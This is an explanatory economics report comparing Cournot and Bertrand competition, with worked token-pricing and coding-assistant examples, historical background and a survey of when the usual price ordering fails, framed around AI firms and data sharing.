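# Cournot and Bertrand competition between AI firms, and what each implies for sharing data

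## What are Cournot and Bertrand competition?

Cournot and Bertrand competition are the two standard models of an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the price. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and prices adjust until buyers take everything on offer. In Bertrand competition, each firm chooses its price, taking its rivals' prices as given, and sells as much as buyers demand from it at those prices. The two models can give very different prices and profits for the same firms, costs and customers.

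The difference matters for AI because a handful of firms make the leading models and rivals often hold data that would improve each other's models. A firm that shares data with a rival may end up with a better model and a stronger competitor. How much the stronger competitor hurts the firm depends on how the two compete. We therefore need to know which kind of competition describes a given AI market and what it implies for sharing data.

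### Two firms selling the same thing

Take two firms that rent out the same freely downloadable language model. Customers can't tell one firm's answers from the other's, so both firms' output fetches the same price. Suppose that price, in dollars per million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), is

P = 10 − Q

where Q is the two firms' combined sales in trillions of tokens a month. (The numbers are invented.) Each firm spends $1 on computing to process another million tokens. That $1 is its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Its markup is the price minus the marginal cost.

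Under Cournot competition, if firm 2 sells 3 trillion tokens, firm 1 faces the price P = 7 − q1, where q1 is its own sales. Economists call this firm 1's residual demand, meaning the demand it faces while its rivals' choices stay fixed. Firm 1's profit is (7 − q1 − 1) × q1, which is largest at q1 = 3. The price is then $4, the markup is $3 and the firm earns $9 million a month. Selling 4 trillion tokens would lower the price to $3 and selling 2 trillion would raise it to $5, but either way profit would fall to $8 million. Firm 2 is in the same position, so when each firm sells 3 trillion tokens, neither gains by changing its own choice alone. Such a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

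John Nash gave the general definition in the middle of the twentieth century, but Cournot had used the same reasoning in 1838. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, he imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who supply the same market at no cost, and traced how they would reach the equilibrium by replying to each other in turn. With the numbers above, a firm's best reply to a rival selling q2 is (9 − q2)/2. If firm 1 starts at 4.5, firm 2 replies with 2.25, firm 1 drops to about 3.4, firm 2 rises to about 2.8, and the steps keep shrinking as both approach 3.

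Cournot also asked why the owners don't behave as one monopolist, since both would earn more. A monopolist with these costs would sell 4.5 trillion tokens at $5.50 and make $20.25 million, or about $10.1 million for each firm. But if firm 2 keeps to its half, 2.25 trillion, firm 1 can raise its own sales to about 3.4 trillion and earn $11.4 million. Cournot concluded that only a formal agreement could keep the price at the monopoly level. He also showed that the price keeps falling as producers join the market. In the example, it would be $3.25 with three firms and $2 with eight.

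The same two firms could instead compete on price, starting from $4 each. If firm 1 charges $3.99, it takes every customer, sells 6.01 trillion tokens and earns almost $18 million, about twice what it had before. Firm 2 has the same reason to undercut firm 1, and both firms have a reason to keep cutting while the price is above $1. At $1, neither firm has a reason to change its price, because it would lose all its customers by charging more and lose money by charging less. Both firms therefore price at cost and make no profit.

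| | Price | Total sales (trillion tokens) | Combined profit | Consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monopolist | $5.50 | 4.5 | $20.25m | $10.1m |
| Two Cournot firms | $4.00 | 6 | $18m | $18m |
| Two Bertrand firms | $1.00 | 9 | $0 | $40.5m |

(Consumer surplus is what buyers would have paid for their purchases minus what they did pay.)

Economists call the last row the Bertrand paradox. Adding a second seller brings the price down from the monopoly level to cost, and adding a third doesn't lower it further. This result requires equal costs. If firm 1 could process a million tokens for 80 cents, it would charge just under $1, take the whole market and keep a margin of nearly 20 cents as long as its rival's cost stayed higher.

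In practice, two firms that share a market usually do make a profit. One reason is that a firm with limited capacity can't serve every customer, so it gains less from undercutting its rival. Another is that the two firms' products are seldom identical, and the models in the rest of the report build on this difference.

### What Cournot and Bertrand wrote

Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”*, went back to both texts and rejected most of the textbook story, in which Cournot had firms choose quantities and the mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that real firms choose prices. Cournot's monopolist looks for the best price, and each of his two spring owners adjusts his price to reach the sales he wants. Only one of the forty sections in which Cournot deals with price theory treats quantity as the seller's choice, and there he says he does so for convenience. The textbooks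 are right that Cournot had each owner treat the other's output as fixed.

Bertrand made his objection in one paragraph of a review published in 1883, forty-five years after Cournot's book. He wrote that an owner who alone cut his price would attract nearly all the buyers, so there is "no limit to the downward movement" and hence no solution. He did not say that the price would settle at cost. Magnan de Bornier reads him as believing that the two owners would collude.

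The model now named after Bertrand took shape later. According to Magnan de Bornier, the American economist Irving Fisher was the first to compare assuming that a rival's output is fixed with assuming that its price is fixed, and to say that the fixed-price assumption leads to the competitive result. He did so in 1898. Edward Chamberlin and Harold Hotelling spread the idea in 1929, and George Stigler put it in its modern form in 1940. Historians disagree on whom to credit, and *Give to Caesar What is Caesar's* traces price competition between two firms to Wilhelm Launhardt's writing in 1885.

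The Cournot and Bertrand models differ in what a firm expects its rival to hold fixed, which is output in Cournot and price in Bertrand. If firm 2's output stays at 3 trillion tokens, it makes no difference whether firm 1 chooses to sell 3 trillion tokens or to charge $4, because each choice implies the other. A small price cut by firm 1 wins a few extra sales if firm 2's output is fixed, but the whole market if firm 2's price is fixed. Publishing a price list therefore does not by itself make an AI company a Bertrand competitor.

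### Products that differ

For two firms whose products differ, the standard demand system is

p1 = 1 − q1 − γq2
p2 = 1 − q2 − γq1

Here p1 and q1 are the first firm's price and quantity, and p2 and q2 are the second firm's. The units are chosen so that the highest price anyone would pay and the rate at which a firm's own sales lower its price both equal 1. The only remaining parameter is γ, the substitutability of the products, which measures how alike they are to buyers.

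Two coding assistants that do much the same work might have a γ of 0.9. If each firm sells 0.3 units, each gets a price of 1 − 0.3 − 0.27 = 0.43, because the rival's sales lower the price almost as much as the firm's own. For a coding assistant and an image generator, γ is close to 0 because hardly anyone buys one in place of the other, so each firm's price would be about 0.7 at the same sales. γ is negative for complements, such as a coding assistant and a service that hosts the programs it writes. At γ = −0.5, each firm's price would be 0.85, since more sales of one product make the other worth more. At γ = 1, the products are identical and demand takes the same form as in the token example.

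The same system solved for quantities shows what a price cut does:

q1 = (1 − γ − p1 + γp2) / (1 − γ²)

When γ is 0.9, a firm that lowers its price by 0.01 sells about 0.053 more, and about 0.047 of that is taken from its rival. When γ is 0, it sells 0.01 more and the rival loses nothing. As γ approaches 1, the response to a price cut grows without limit, and demand approaches the all-or-nothing case of the Bertrand paradox. When γ is below 1, a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some customers, so firms that set prices can charge more than cost.

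*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023), the main study of data sharing under the two models, uses this system for any number of firms. Each firm's price then falls by γ times the combined sales of its rivals. The same γ applies to every pair of products, which suits three coding assistants better than two coding assistants and an image generator.

Economists derive these demand equations from the preferences of a buyer with the utility function

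U = q1 + q2 − ½(q1² + q2² + 2γq1q2) + g

where g is spending on everything else. The first unit of either product is worth 1 to this buyer. Each further unit of the first product is worth less, at a rate of 1 for every unit of it already in hand and γ for every unit of the other product. The buyer stops when the last unit is worth exactly its price, and that condition is the demand equation p1 = 1 − q1 − γq2.

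Economists usually cite Dixit (1979), *A Model of Duopoly Suggesting a Theory of Entry Barriers*, for the linear demand system. Choné and Linnemer (2020), *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, found that it was in use well before then. Martin Shubik built a business game around linear demand in the early 1960s and developed it at IBM with Richard Levitan. From the mid-1960s, the two derived the demand equations from quadratic utility.

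This convenient model assumes that one representative buyer stands for the whole market and buys some of every product, whereas most real customers pick one or two. Choné and Linnemer report that by the end of the 1980s many economists thought this a poor foundation. They also show that linear demand can come from many different customers, each either choosing between two particular products or loyal to a single one, provided that an equal rise in all prices lowers the demand for every product.

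The utility function also rules out income effects, so a buyer who becomes richer spends all the extra money on other things. This assumption is harmless for a household with one chatbot subscription but harder to accept for a start-up whose largest bill is for model access.

γ also has limits. Amir, Erickson and Jin (2015), in *On the microeconomic foundations of linear demand for differentiated products*, show that the derivation works only if the utility function is strictly concave, meaning that the buyer always values a mixture of products more than the average of the extremes. For substitutes, this requires a γ below 1, however many firms there are. For complements, the lower limit rises with the number of firms, from −1 with two to −½ with three, and near the limit the equations hold only if the buyer has an enormous income. Amir and colleagues advise being suspicious of any result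 that relies on linear demand outside these bounds. Rival AI firms mostly sell substitutes, for which the system is more reliable.

### Firms that sell AI and firms that run on it

Two kinds of firm compete on AI. One kind sells access to models, by subscription or by the token. For these firms, the model is the product, γ measures how readily customers switch from one firm's model to another's, and the marginal cost is mostly the computing needed to answer one more request.

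The other kind of firm sells something else and uses a model to make or deliver it. Tsoy and Konstantinov give the example of a city where a few taxi companies share the market. Each company collects data on traffic and on where people want rides, and trains a model on it to schedule drivers. A company's quantity is the number of kilometres it drives for customers, its price is the fare per kilometre, and γ depends on things like how much the companies' cars and the districts they serve differ. A better model can cut a company's costs by reducing the time drivers spend in traffic jams, or make the service worth more by reducing the time passengers wait.

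Tsoy and Konstantinov use the version in which a better model lowers costs, and they show that the version in which it improves the product is equivalent. If a better model makes each kilometre as useful to passengers as 1.25 kilometres were before, the firm's cost per unit of usefulness falls by a fifth. The mathematics is the same as if the model had saved fuel and wages.

This equivalence lets one analysis cover both kinds of firm, but it fits the second kind better. For a firm that sells access to a model, it implies that several answers from a worse model can replace one from a better model. That may be roughly true of routine work such as sorting documents, but not of a hard programming task that the worse model can't do however many times the customer asks.

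Cournot competition may better describe taxi companies, and Bertrand competition may better describe firms that sell access to AI models. A taxi company has to find cars and drivers before it can sell many more kilometres, while an AI firm with spare computing power can take on new customers at once.

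## Why does setting quantities lead to higher prices than setting prices?

A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival. In the Cournot model, the rival's output is fixed, so it can't serve all of them, and its price rises until some turn back. In the Bertrand model, the rival's price is fixed, and it serves everyone who comes. A Cournot firm therefore loses fewer sales than a Bertrand firm when it raises its price, so it charges more. We can work out how much more from the demand system for two differentiated products.

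### The two equilibria

Suppose both firms have the same marginal cost c, which is below 1, the highest price anyone would pay. A Cournot firm takes its rival's quantity q2 as given and chooses q1 to maximise its profit:

(1 − q1 − γq2 − c) × q1

Selling slightly more brings in the markup on the extra sales but lowers the price of everything the firm already sells. The price falls one for one with the firm's own sales, so the gain and the loss balance when the markup equals q1. The firm's best reply to q2 is then

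q1 = (1 − c − γq2) / 2

Firm 2's best reply has the same form, and the two replies agree when each firm sells (1 − c)/(2 + γ). Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, give the same derivation. Because the markup equals the quantity,

Cournot markup = (1 − c) / (2 + γ)
Cournot profit = (1 − c)² / (2 + γ)²

A Bertrand firm takes p2 as given and chooses p1 to maximise

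(p1 − c) × (1 − γ − p1 + γp2) / (1 − γ²)

A small price rise earns more on each remaining sale, but the firm's sales fall by 1/(1 − γ²) times the rise. The gain and the loss now balance when the markup equals (1 − γ²) × q1, which is less than q1. The best reply is

p1 = (1 + c − γ + γp2) / 2

and when both firms follow it,

Bertrand markup = (1 − c)(1 − γ) / (2 − γ)
Bertrand profit = (1 − c)²(1 − γ) / ((2 − γ)²(1 + γ))

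The Cournot markup exceeds the Bertrand markup by (1 − c)γ²/(4 − γ²). This gap is zero for unrelated products and grows as the products become more alike. With a marginal cost of zero, the prices and the profits per firm are:

| γ | Cournot price | Bertrand price | Cournot profit | Bertrand profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.444 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
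| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 0.077 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |

In the first row, each firm is a monopolist in its own market. In the last row, the products are identical, and the results match the token example.

Whether firms compete on quantity or price makes little difference to profits until their products are fairly similar. At γ = 0.2, a Cournot firm earns less than half a percent more than a Bertrand firm. At γ = 0.5, it earns 8% more, and at γ = 0.8, 65% more.

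### What a price change does to sales

Suppose two firms sell coding assistants with γ = 0.8 and no marginal cost. If firm 1 raises its price by 0.01 while firm 2's quantity is fixed, firm 1 loses 0.01 units of sales. If firm 2's price is fixed instead, firm 1 loses 0.01/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.028 units. Firm 2 gains about 0.022 of those units, and neither firm sells the rest.

The loss is smaller in the first case because firm 2's price rises. Firm 2 has nothing more to sell, so when customers turn to it from firm 1, its price goes up by 0.008, or γ times firm 1's increase. This makes firm 1's product attractive again to some of those customers, and the strength of that effect also depends on γ. The difference between the two models therefore depends on γ squared.

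Suppose both firms charge the Cournot price of 0.357 and sell 0.357 units each. If firm 1 cuts its price by 0.01, it loses about 0.0036 on its existing sales. If firm 2 keeps its quantity fixed, firm 1 gains only about 0.0036 from new sales, so the cut is not worth making. If firm 2 keeps its price fixed instead, firm 1 gains about 0.0099 from new sales, which makes the cut profitable.

Firm 1 would then do best to cut its price to 0.243. Its profit would rise from 0.128 to 0.164, and firm 2 would keep less than a third of its sales. Firm 2's best reply would be 0.197, firm 1's next reply would be 0.179, and the prices would eventually settle at 0.167.

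In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) explain the higher prices in terms of residual demand: a firm's sales respond more strongly to its own price when its rival's price is fixed than when its rival's quantity is fixed.

*Modeling the intensity of competition* (Bonanno, 2026) measures the difference another way, by letting each firm care about its rival's profit as well as its own. Price-setting firms charge the Bertrand price if they ignore the rival's profit, the Cournot price if they value each dollar of it at γ dollars, and the monopoly price if they value it as much as their own. So when γ is 0.8, two selfish Cournot firms charge as much as two price-setting firms that each value a dollar of the other's profit at 80 cents.

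### Which outcome is less competitive?

Economists who call Cournot competition "less competitive" than Bertrand competition may mean that prices or markups are higher, that firms sell less, that firms earn more, that buyers are worse off, or that total welfare (consumer surplus plus profits) is lower. All of these are true when two firms have equal costs and sell substitute products.

In the coding assistant example, a joint monopoly is a single owner of both products. It charges more than two Cournot firms because it takes into account that extra sales of one product lower the price of the other. *Standardization and the Stability of Collusion* (Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki, 1997) lists the profit formulas for all three cases. The utility function behind the demand system gives a consumer surplus of (1 + γ)q² when each firm sells q.

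| | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint monopoly | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.417 |
| Cournot | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.128 | 0.230 | 0.485 |
| Bertrand | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.077 | 0.386 | 0.540 |
| Price equal to cost | 0 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

If the most anyone would pay is $100 a month, the monopoly charges $50, the Cournot firms $36 and the Bertrand firms $17. The Cournot price is well below the monopoly's, but the Cournot firms' profits are still much closer to the monopoly's than to the Bertrand firms', because moving slightly away from the most profitable price reduces profit only a little.

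Compared with Cournot competition, Bertrand competition raises consumer surplus by 0.156 and lowers the two firms' combined profit by 0.101, so buyers gain more than the firms lose. Bertrand competition achieves 97% of the greatest possible welfare, Cournot competition 87% and the monopoly 75%.

These figures all assume that the firms compete only once. Firms that compete repeatedly may be able to keep the monopoly price by threatening to return to normal competition if either one undercuts. Lambertini and colleagues calculate how much the firms must value future profit for this threat to work. At γ = 0.8, a dollar of profit next period must be worth at least 52 cents today under Cournot and 61 cents under Bertrand, so collusion is harder for price-setting firms. But when the products are identical, the thresholds are 53 cents and 50 cents, so collusion is slightly easier for price-setting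 firms.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

In the Cournot game, a firm's best reply is to sell γ/2 fewer units for each extra unit its rival sells. In the Bertrand game, its best reply is to raise its price by γ/2 for each one-unit increase in its rival's price. Quantities are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that an increase by one firm leads the other to cut back, while prices are strategic complements, meaning that an increase by one leads the other to increase too. Jeremy Bulow and colleagues introduced these terms in 1985. They describe the firms' choices, not their products, so two coding assistants can be substitutes for buyers while their prices are strategic complements.

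When one firm's costs change, its rival responds differently in the two models. In a numerical example of Bonanno's that corresponds to γ = 0.5, two firms with a unit cost of 1 each charge 4 in the Bertrand equilibrium. If firm 1's cost drops to zero, it lowers its price to 3.47, and firm 2 lowers its own price to 3.87 although its costs haven't changed. In the Cournot equilibrium, each firm at first sells 10.8 units. After the same cost reduction, firm 1 sells 12.4 and firm 2 cuts its sales to 10.4.

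When firm 1's cost falls, firm 2 responds by cutting its price in the Bertrand game and its output in the Cournot game. With Bonanno's numbers, firm 2 loses about 9% of its profit under Bertrand and 7% under Cournot. A firm that gives its rival useful data is in firm 2's position, because the data lowers the rival's cost.

The slopes of the firms' replies can't be the whole reason the Cournot price is higher. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which studies AI agents that set prices, takes Bertrand industries to be more competitive because prices are strategic complements and quantities are strategic substitutes. But in Bonanno's family of price-setting games, prices are strategic complements at almost every level of concern for the rival's profit, and the outcomes still range from the monopoly price to prices below Bertrand's.

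Complements, such as a coding assistant and a hosting service, give a second reason to doubt that the slopes explain the ordering of prices. For complements, γ is negative and both slopes reverse, so a firm responds to a higher price for the other product by lowering its own, and to higher sales of the other product by selling more. The ordering of prices does not reverse, because the gap between the markups depends on γ² and is positive whatever the sign of γ.

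At γ = −0.5 and zero cost, the Cournot price is 0.667 and the Bertrand price is 0.6. Residual demand again accounts for the difference. When the coding assistant becomes cheaper, more people want hosting. The host serves them all if its price is fixed, but if its capacity is fixed, the price of hosting rises and deters some of them, so the assistant gains fewer customers.

In this case, Bertrand firms charge less than Cournot firms but earn more, 0.48 each against 0.444, so price and profit no longer agree as measures of competition. A single owner of both products would charge only 0.5 and earn 0.5 on each, because it would consider that a cheaper assistant increases demand for hosting. Separate firms ignore this benefit and charge more than the price that maximizes their combined profit, though Bertrand firms come closer to that price than Cournot firms do.

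### If firms could choose how to compete

Firms selling substitutes earn more under Cournot competition than under Bertrand competition, so they would presumably prefer to compete in quantities. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, asked whether each firm would choose to do so on its own. In their model, each firm first commits to one of two types of contract with its customers. Under a quantity contract, it sells a set amount at whatever price customers will pay for that amount, while under a price contract, it supplies whatever customers demand at a set price. Both firms then choose their actual quantities or prices.

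Singh and Vives proved that when the products are substitutes, the quantity contract is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other firm does. For complements, the price contract is dominant. Lambertini and Rossini (1998), in *Endogenous Choice of Capacity and Product Innovation in a Differentiated Duopoly*, give the profits for all four combinations. For the two coding assistants, with firm 1's profit first in each cell, they are:

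| | Firm 2 commits to a quantity | Firm 2 commits to a price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 commits to a quantity | 0.128, 0.128 | 0.120, 0.072 |
| Firm 1 commits to a price | 0.072, 0.120 | 0.077, 0.077 |

If firm 2 commits to a quantity, firm 1 earns 0.128 with a quantity contract and 0.072 with a price contract. If firm 2 commits to a price, firm 1 earns 0.120 with a quantity contract and 0.077 with a price contract. Firm 1 earns more with the quantity contract in both cases, and the same is true for firm 2, so both firms choose quantities and reach the Cournot equilibrium.

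A firm's contract matters because it changes the other firm's residual demand. Suppose firm 2 has a price contract. If firm 1 has one too, firm 2 knows that firm 1 will serve any customers firm 2 loses, and it charges 0.167. If firm 1 has committed to a quantity instead, firm 2 loses fewer sales by raising its price, and it charges 0.269. Firm 1 then sells 0.577 units at 0.208, up from 0.463 units at 0.167.

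Each firm's best choice is also best for the pair, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. But buyers' surplus falls from 0.386 when both firms set prices to 0.230 when both set quantities.

The result depends on firms keeping their commitments. In the example's Cournot equilibrium, each extra sale at the going price would add 0.357 to a firm's profit. If its rival raised its price, a firm with a quantity contract would therefore want to break the contract and serve the customers who switched. A rival that expects this will act as if the firm had a price contract. A quantity commitment is more believable if the firm can't expand quickly, which is why capacity matters so much in deciding which model fits a market.

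Lambertini and Rossini also object that a firm needs more capacity with a quantity contract, because it sells more than it would with a price contract, given what its rival does. If capacity is expensive enough, the quantity contract may no longer be the better choice. This is unlikely in the example if every unit of capacity costs the same. Against a rival with a price contract, the quantity contract earns about 0.37 more revenue for each extra unit of capacity. Capacity would have to cost more than that per unit to change firm 1's choice, and neither firm's price is that high under any combination of contracts.

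### More firms and other kinds of demand

Singh and Vives are usually cited for the result that Cournot prices are higher than Bertrand prices, but others had compared the two earlier. Choné and Linnemer found that Richard Levitan and Martin Shubik had compared them for substitutes by 1967. Bonanno reports that Hathaway and Rickard proved in 1979 that with two firms and very general demand and costs, at least one of the two Cournot prices must be above the Bertrand price for the same product. Singh and Vives covered firms with different costs and demand, and both substitutes and complements, but assumed linear demand and a constant marginal cost for each firm.

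In 1985, two papers showed how far the result extends beyond linear demand. Cheng's *Comparing Bertrand and Cournot Equilibria* (1985) uses a geometric argument to show that, with two firms, Cournot prices are higher than Bertrand prices under fairly general assumptions. It also confirms that the quantity contract is the dominant strategy for substitutes and the price contract for complements.

*On the efficiency of Bertrand and Cournot equilibria with product differentiation* (Vives, 1985) covers any number of firms. If demand treats all the products alike and each game has only one equilibrium, then under some technical conditions Cournot competition gives higher prices, higher profits and lower quantities than Bertrand competition. As the number of firms n grows, both equilibria approach the efficient outcome, where price equals marginal cost, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.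 With linear demand, γ = 0.8 and no marginal cost, ten firms would charge 0.109 under Cournot and 0.026 under Bertrand. With twenty firms, the Cournot price would be 0.058.

Vives also considered demand that is asymmetric across products. If each firm's best price rises continuously with its rivals' prices, then for any Cournot equilibrium there is a Bertrand equilibrium with lower prices. Here strategic complementarity is a condition for the result, but not its cause. Starting from Cournot prices, each firm wants to cut its price if it expects the others' prices to stay fixed. Strategic complementarity means that each cut leads rivals to cut further, so all prices fall together. If some firms responded to a cut by raising their prices, the final prices could be higher than under Cournot for some products and lower for others.

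Miller and Pazgal report that Singh and Vives showed that even when demand is not linear, Cournot competition gives higher prices than Bertrand competition if the products are substitutes, and lower quantities if they are complements. The ordering holds for whichever choice is a strategic complement, which is price for substitutes and quantity for complements.

*Comparing Cournot and Bertrand equilibria revisited* covers markets with linear demand and costs, any number of firms, and any mixture of substitutes and complements. In these markets, a single firm's price may be lower under Cournot than under Bertrand, but its ratio of markup to output is always higher. A firm that maximises profit sets this ratio equal to the steepness of its residual demand curve, which is the amount by which its price falls for each extra unit it sells. For the coding assistants, that amount is 1 under Cournot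 and 0.36 under Bertrand.

Amir and Jin's *Cournot and Bertrand equilibria compared* (2001) also found that Bertrand competition leads to lower ratios of markup to output, a lower average price and a larger average output than Cournot competition. Its counterexamples show that without strategic complementarity in one of the two games, the individual prices and quantities cannot be clearly ordered.

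## When does the ordering fail?

The results so far take the firms' costs, products and number as given, and most treat the firms as alike. When economists change these assumptions one at a time, Bertrand prices usually stay below Cournot prices, but in some cases firms earn more under Bertrand competition, and in others buyers are better off under Cournot competition.

### Unequal costs

Suppose firm 1 in the token example still spends $1 to process a million tokens, but firm 2 has older chips and spends $4. Under Cournot competition, the price is $5. Firm 1 sells 4 trillion tokens a month and earns $16 million, while firm 2 sells 1 trillion and earns $1 million. Under Bertrand competition, firm 1 charges just under $4, takes every customer and sells 6 trillion tokens. It earns almost $18 million, which is more than the $17 million the two firms earn together under Cournot competition.

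*Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs* (Zanchettin, 2003) explains this with two effects. Price competition lowers the price, which reduces both firms' profits. It also moves sales from the high-cost firm to the low-cost firm, which helps the low-cost firm and makes the industry's production cheaper. As the cost gap widens, the effect on sales grows and the effect on the price shrinks.

| Firm 2's cost | Firm 1's profit, Cournot | Firm 1's profit, Bertrand | Combined profit, Cournot | Combined profit, Bertrand |
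| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | $9m | $0 | $18m | $0 |
| $2.00 | $11.1m | $8m | $16.6m | $8m |
| $3.00 | $13.4m | $14m | $16.2m | $14m |
| $4.00 | $16m | $18m | $17m | $18m |
| $5.50 | $20.25m | $20.25m | $20.25m | $20.25m |

Firm 1 earns more under Bertrand once firm 2's cost exceeds $2.80, and the two firms together earn more once it exceeds about $3.57. At $5.50, firm 2 can't match even firm 1's monopoly price, so the type of competition no longer matters.

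If the products differ, the cost gap has to be larger. For two coding assistants with γ = 0.8, where firm 1's marginal cost is zero, firm 1 earns more under Bertrand if firm 2's marginal cost is between 0.45 and 0.6. At γ = 0.5, the range is 0.72 to 0.75. For identical products, it is 0.2 to 0.5 on the same scale.

Only the profit ranking reverses. Zanchettin shows that Bertrand competition leads to lower prices and higher consumer surplus and total welfare than Cournot competition at every cost gap too small to give firm 1 a monopoly. The profit reversal occurs only where firm 2 would sell nothing under Bertrand. Singh and Vives didn't find it because they considered only firms that would both sell something if each priced at cost.

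An AI firm with its own chips may have much lower costs than one that rents them. But in Zanchettin's model, both firms still earn higher profits under Cournot than under Bertrand, as long as both would keep some customers when they compete on price.

A cost gap also changes how similar the low-cost firm wants the products to be. If firm 2's cost is 0.3 and both firms set prices, firm 1 earns 0.25 when the products are unrelated, 0.157 when γ is 0.8, and 0.21 when they are identical. Its profit rises again because it can drive its rival out when the products are close substitutes.

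### Unequal quality

Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, studied firms with equal costs whose products differ in quality, measured by what the first unit is worth to a buyer. He found that with more than two firms selling substitutes, the highest-quality firm can earn more under Bertrand competition than under Cournot, even when its lower-quality rivals still have customers.

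Suppose ten firms sell chatbots with γ = 0.5 and no marginal cost. The first unit of the best chatbot is worth 1 to a buyer, and the first unit of each of the other nine is worth 0.35. Häckner's formulas then give:

| | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best firm's price | 0.454 | 0.344 |
| Best firm's sales | 0.454 | 0.626 |
| Best firm's profit | 0.206 | 0.215 |
| Combined sales of the other nine | 0.185 | 0.060 |

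As with unequal costs, price competition moves sales to the stronger firm. The gain in profit is small, about 5%, and depends on the number of weak rivals. With three firms and the same γ, the best firm's advantage under Bertrand stays below half a percent. All prices are still lower under Bertrand, and welfare is higher.

Häckner found that when products are complements, some prices can also be higher under price competition than under quantity competition. Price competition makes the high-quality products cheaper, so more people want the low-quality products that go with them, and the firms selling those can raise their prices. With three firms, this requires the other two products to be, on average, more than 3.5 times as good as the low-quality one.

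### Costs that rise with output

An AI firm whose data centres are nearly full may have to pay more for each additional unit of computing. If it undercuts its rivals, it has to serve the whole market at a rising cost, which may not be worthwhile. Dastidar showed in 1995 that firms with identical products and rising marginal costs can therefore have a range of Bertrand equilibria.

*Bertrand versus Cournot with Convex Variable Costs* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2015) gives an example in which convex costs can reverse the usual ordering. Five firms face the demand P = 1 − Q, and each pays 3q² to produce q units. Under Cournot competition, the price is 0.583 and each firm sells 0.083 units. Under Bertrand competition, any price from 0.375 to 0.783 is an equilibrium, so the price can be higher than under Cournot.

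In one of these equilibria, every firm charges 0.75 and sells 0.05 units, for a profit of 0.030. A firm that charged slightly less would sell 0.25 units, but its costs would equal its revenue, leaving no profit. The firms therefore keep charging 0.75. Each earns more than the 0.028 it would under Cournot, and total welfare is lower, at 0.181 against 0.226.

In this equilibrium, the usual ordering of prices, profits and welfare reverses. But the usual ordering holds at 0.55, which is also an equilibrium price. The theory doesn't determine which price the firms will reach, and Delbono and Lambertini point out that the reversal occurs when the firms price as if they were colluding. The result also requires each firm to serve everyone who comes, whereas an AI firm short of computing power can limit how much its customers use.

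### Free entry

Fierce competition can keep firms out of a market. Suppose developing a coding assistant costs 0.1, γ is 0.8 and marginal cost is zero. Two Cournot firms would earn 0.128 each before the development cost, so both enter. Two Bertrand firms would earn only 0.077 each, so only one enters. The Bertrand market has a single seller charging 0.5, while the Cournot market has two sellers charging 0.357. Consumer surplus is 0.125 in the Bertrand market and 0.230 in the Cournot market. Total welfare, after development costs, is 0.275 in the Bertrand market and 0.285 in the Cournot market.

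Mukherjee (2004), in *Price and Quantity competition under free entry*, proved that at least as many firms enter under Cournot as under Bertrand. He also concluded that welfare is higher under Cournot whenever the products are different enough, because the extra firms then add more to welfare than Bertrand's lower prices do.

That conclusion is doubtful because Mukherjee ranks welfare by total output, which works only if the number of firms is the same under both kinds of competition. With γ = 0.2 and an entry cost of 0.04, 16 firms enter under Cournot and 14 under Bertrand. Buyers' surplus is almost the same, at 1.280 under Cournot and 1.274 under Bertrand. Total welfare is higher under Bertrand, at 1.314 against 1.280, because fewer firms pay the entry cost.

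The case for Cournot is therefore stronger when price competition would leave only one firm. The cost of training a leading AI model is the kind of entry cost that can have this effect, although several firms have already paid it.

### Spending on research

In many models, firms do more research under Cournot competition than under Bertrand. When research lowers a firm's cost, its rival responds under Cournot by selling less, which helps the firm. Under Bertrand, the rival responds by cutting its price, which hurts the firm.

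*On the dynamic efficiency of Bertrand and Cournot equilibria* (Qiu, 1997) finds that Cournot firms do more research, but prices are still lower and output higher under Bertrand competition. Total welfare is also higher under Bertrand if research is unproductive, if little of its benefit spills over to the rival, or if the products are very different. But welfare can be higher under Cournot if research is productive, spillovers are strong and the products are close substitutes.

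Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2009), in *Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition*, showed that under similar conditions, even prices can be lower under Cournot. Suppose that the most anyone would pay is 100, that each firm starts with a marginal cost of 70 and that γ is 0.8. Suppose also that a dollar of one firm's research spending helps its rival as much as itself. With research about as productive as in an example of theirs, the equilibria are:

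| | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price without research | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Marginal cost after research | 44.9 | 58.6 |
| Price after research | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| Profit per firm, after research spending | 299 | 114 |

The Cournot firms keep a much larger markup, but they lower their costs so much that buyers still pay less. Both buyers and firms are better off under Cournot.

This result depends on how research spills over. In Qiu's model, when one firm cuts its costs, its rival's costs fall too, and each further cut is more expensive to achieve. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove object that a firm that has done more research than its rival might then prefer to give its next research dollar to the rival and benefit from the spillover. In their model, research spending spills over rather than cost reductions, and this problem doesn't arise.

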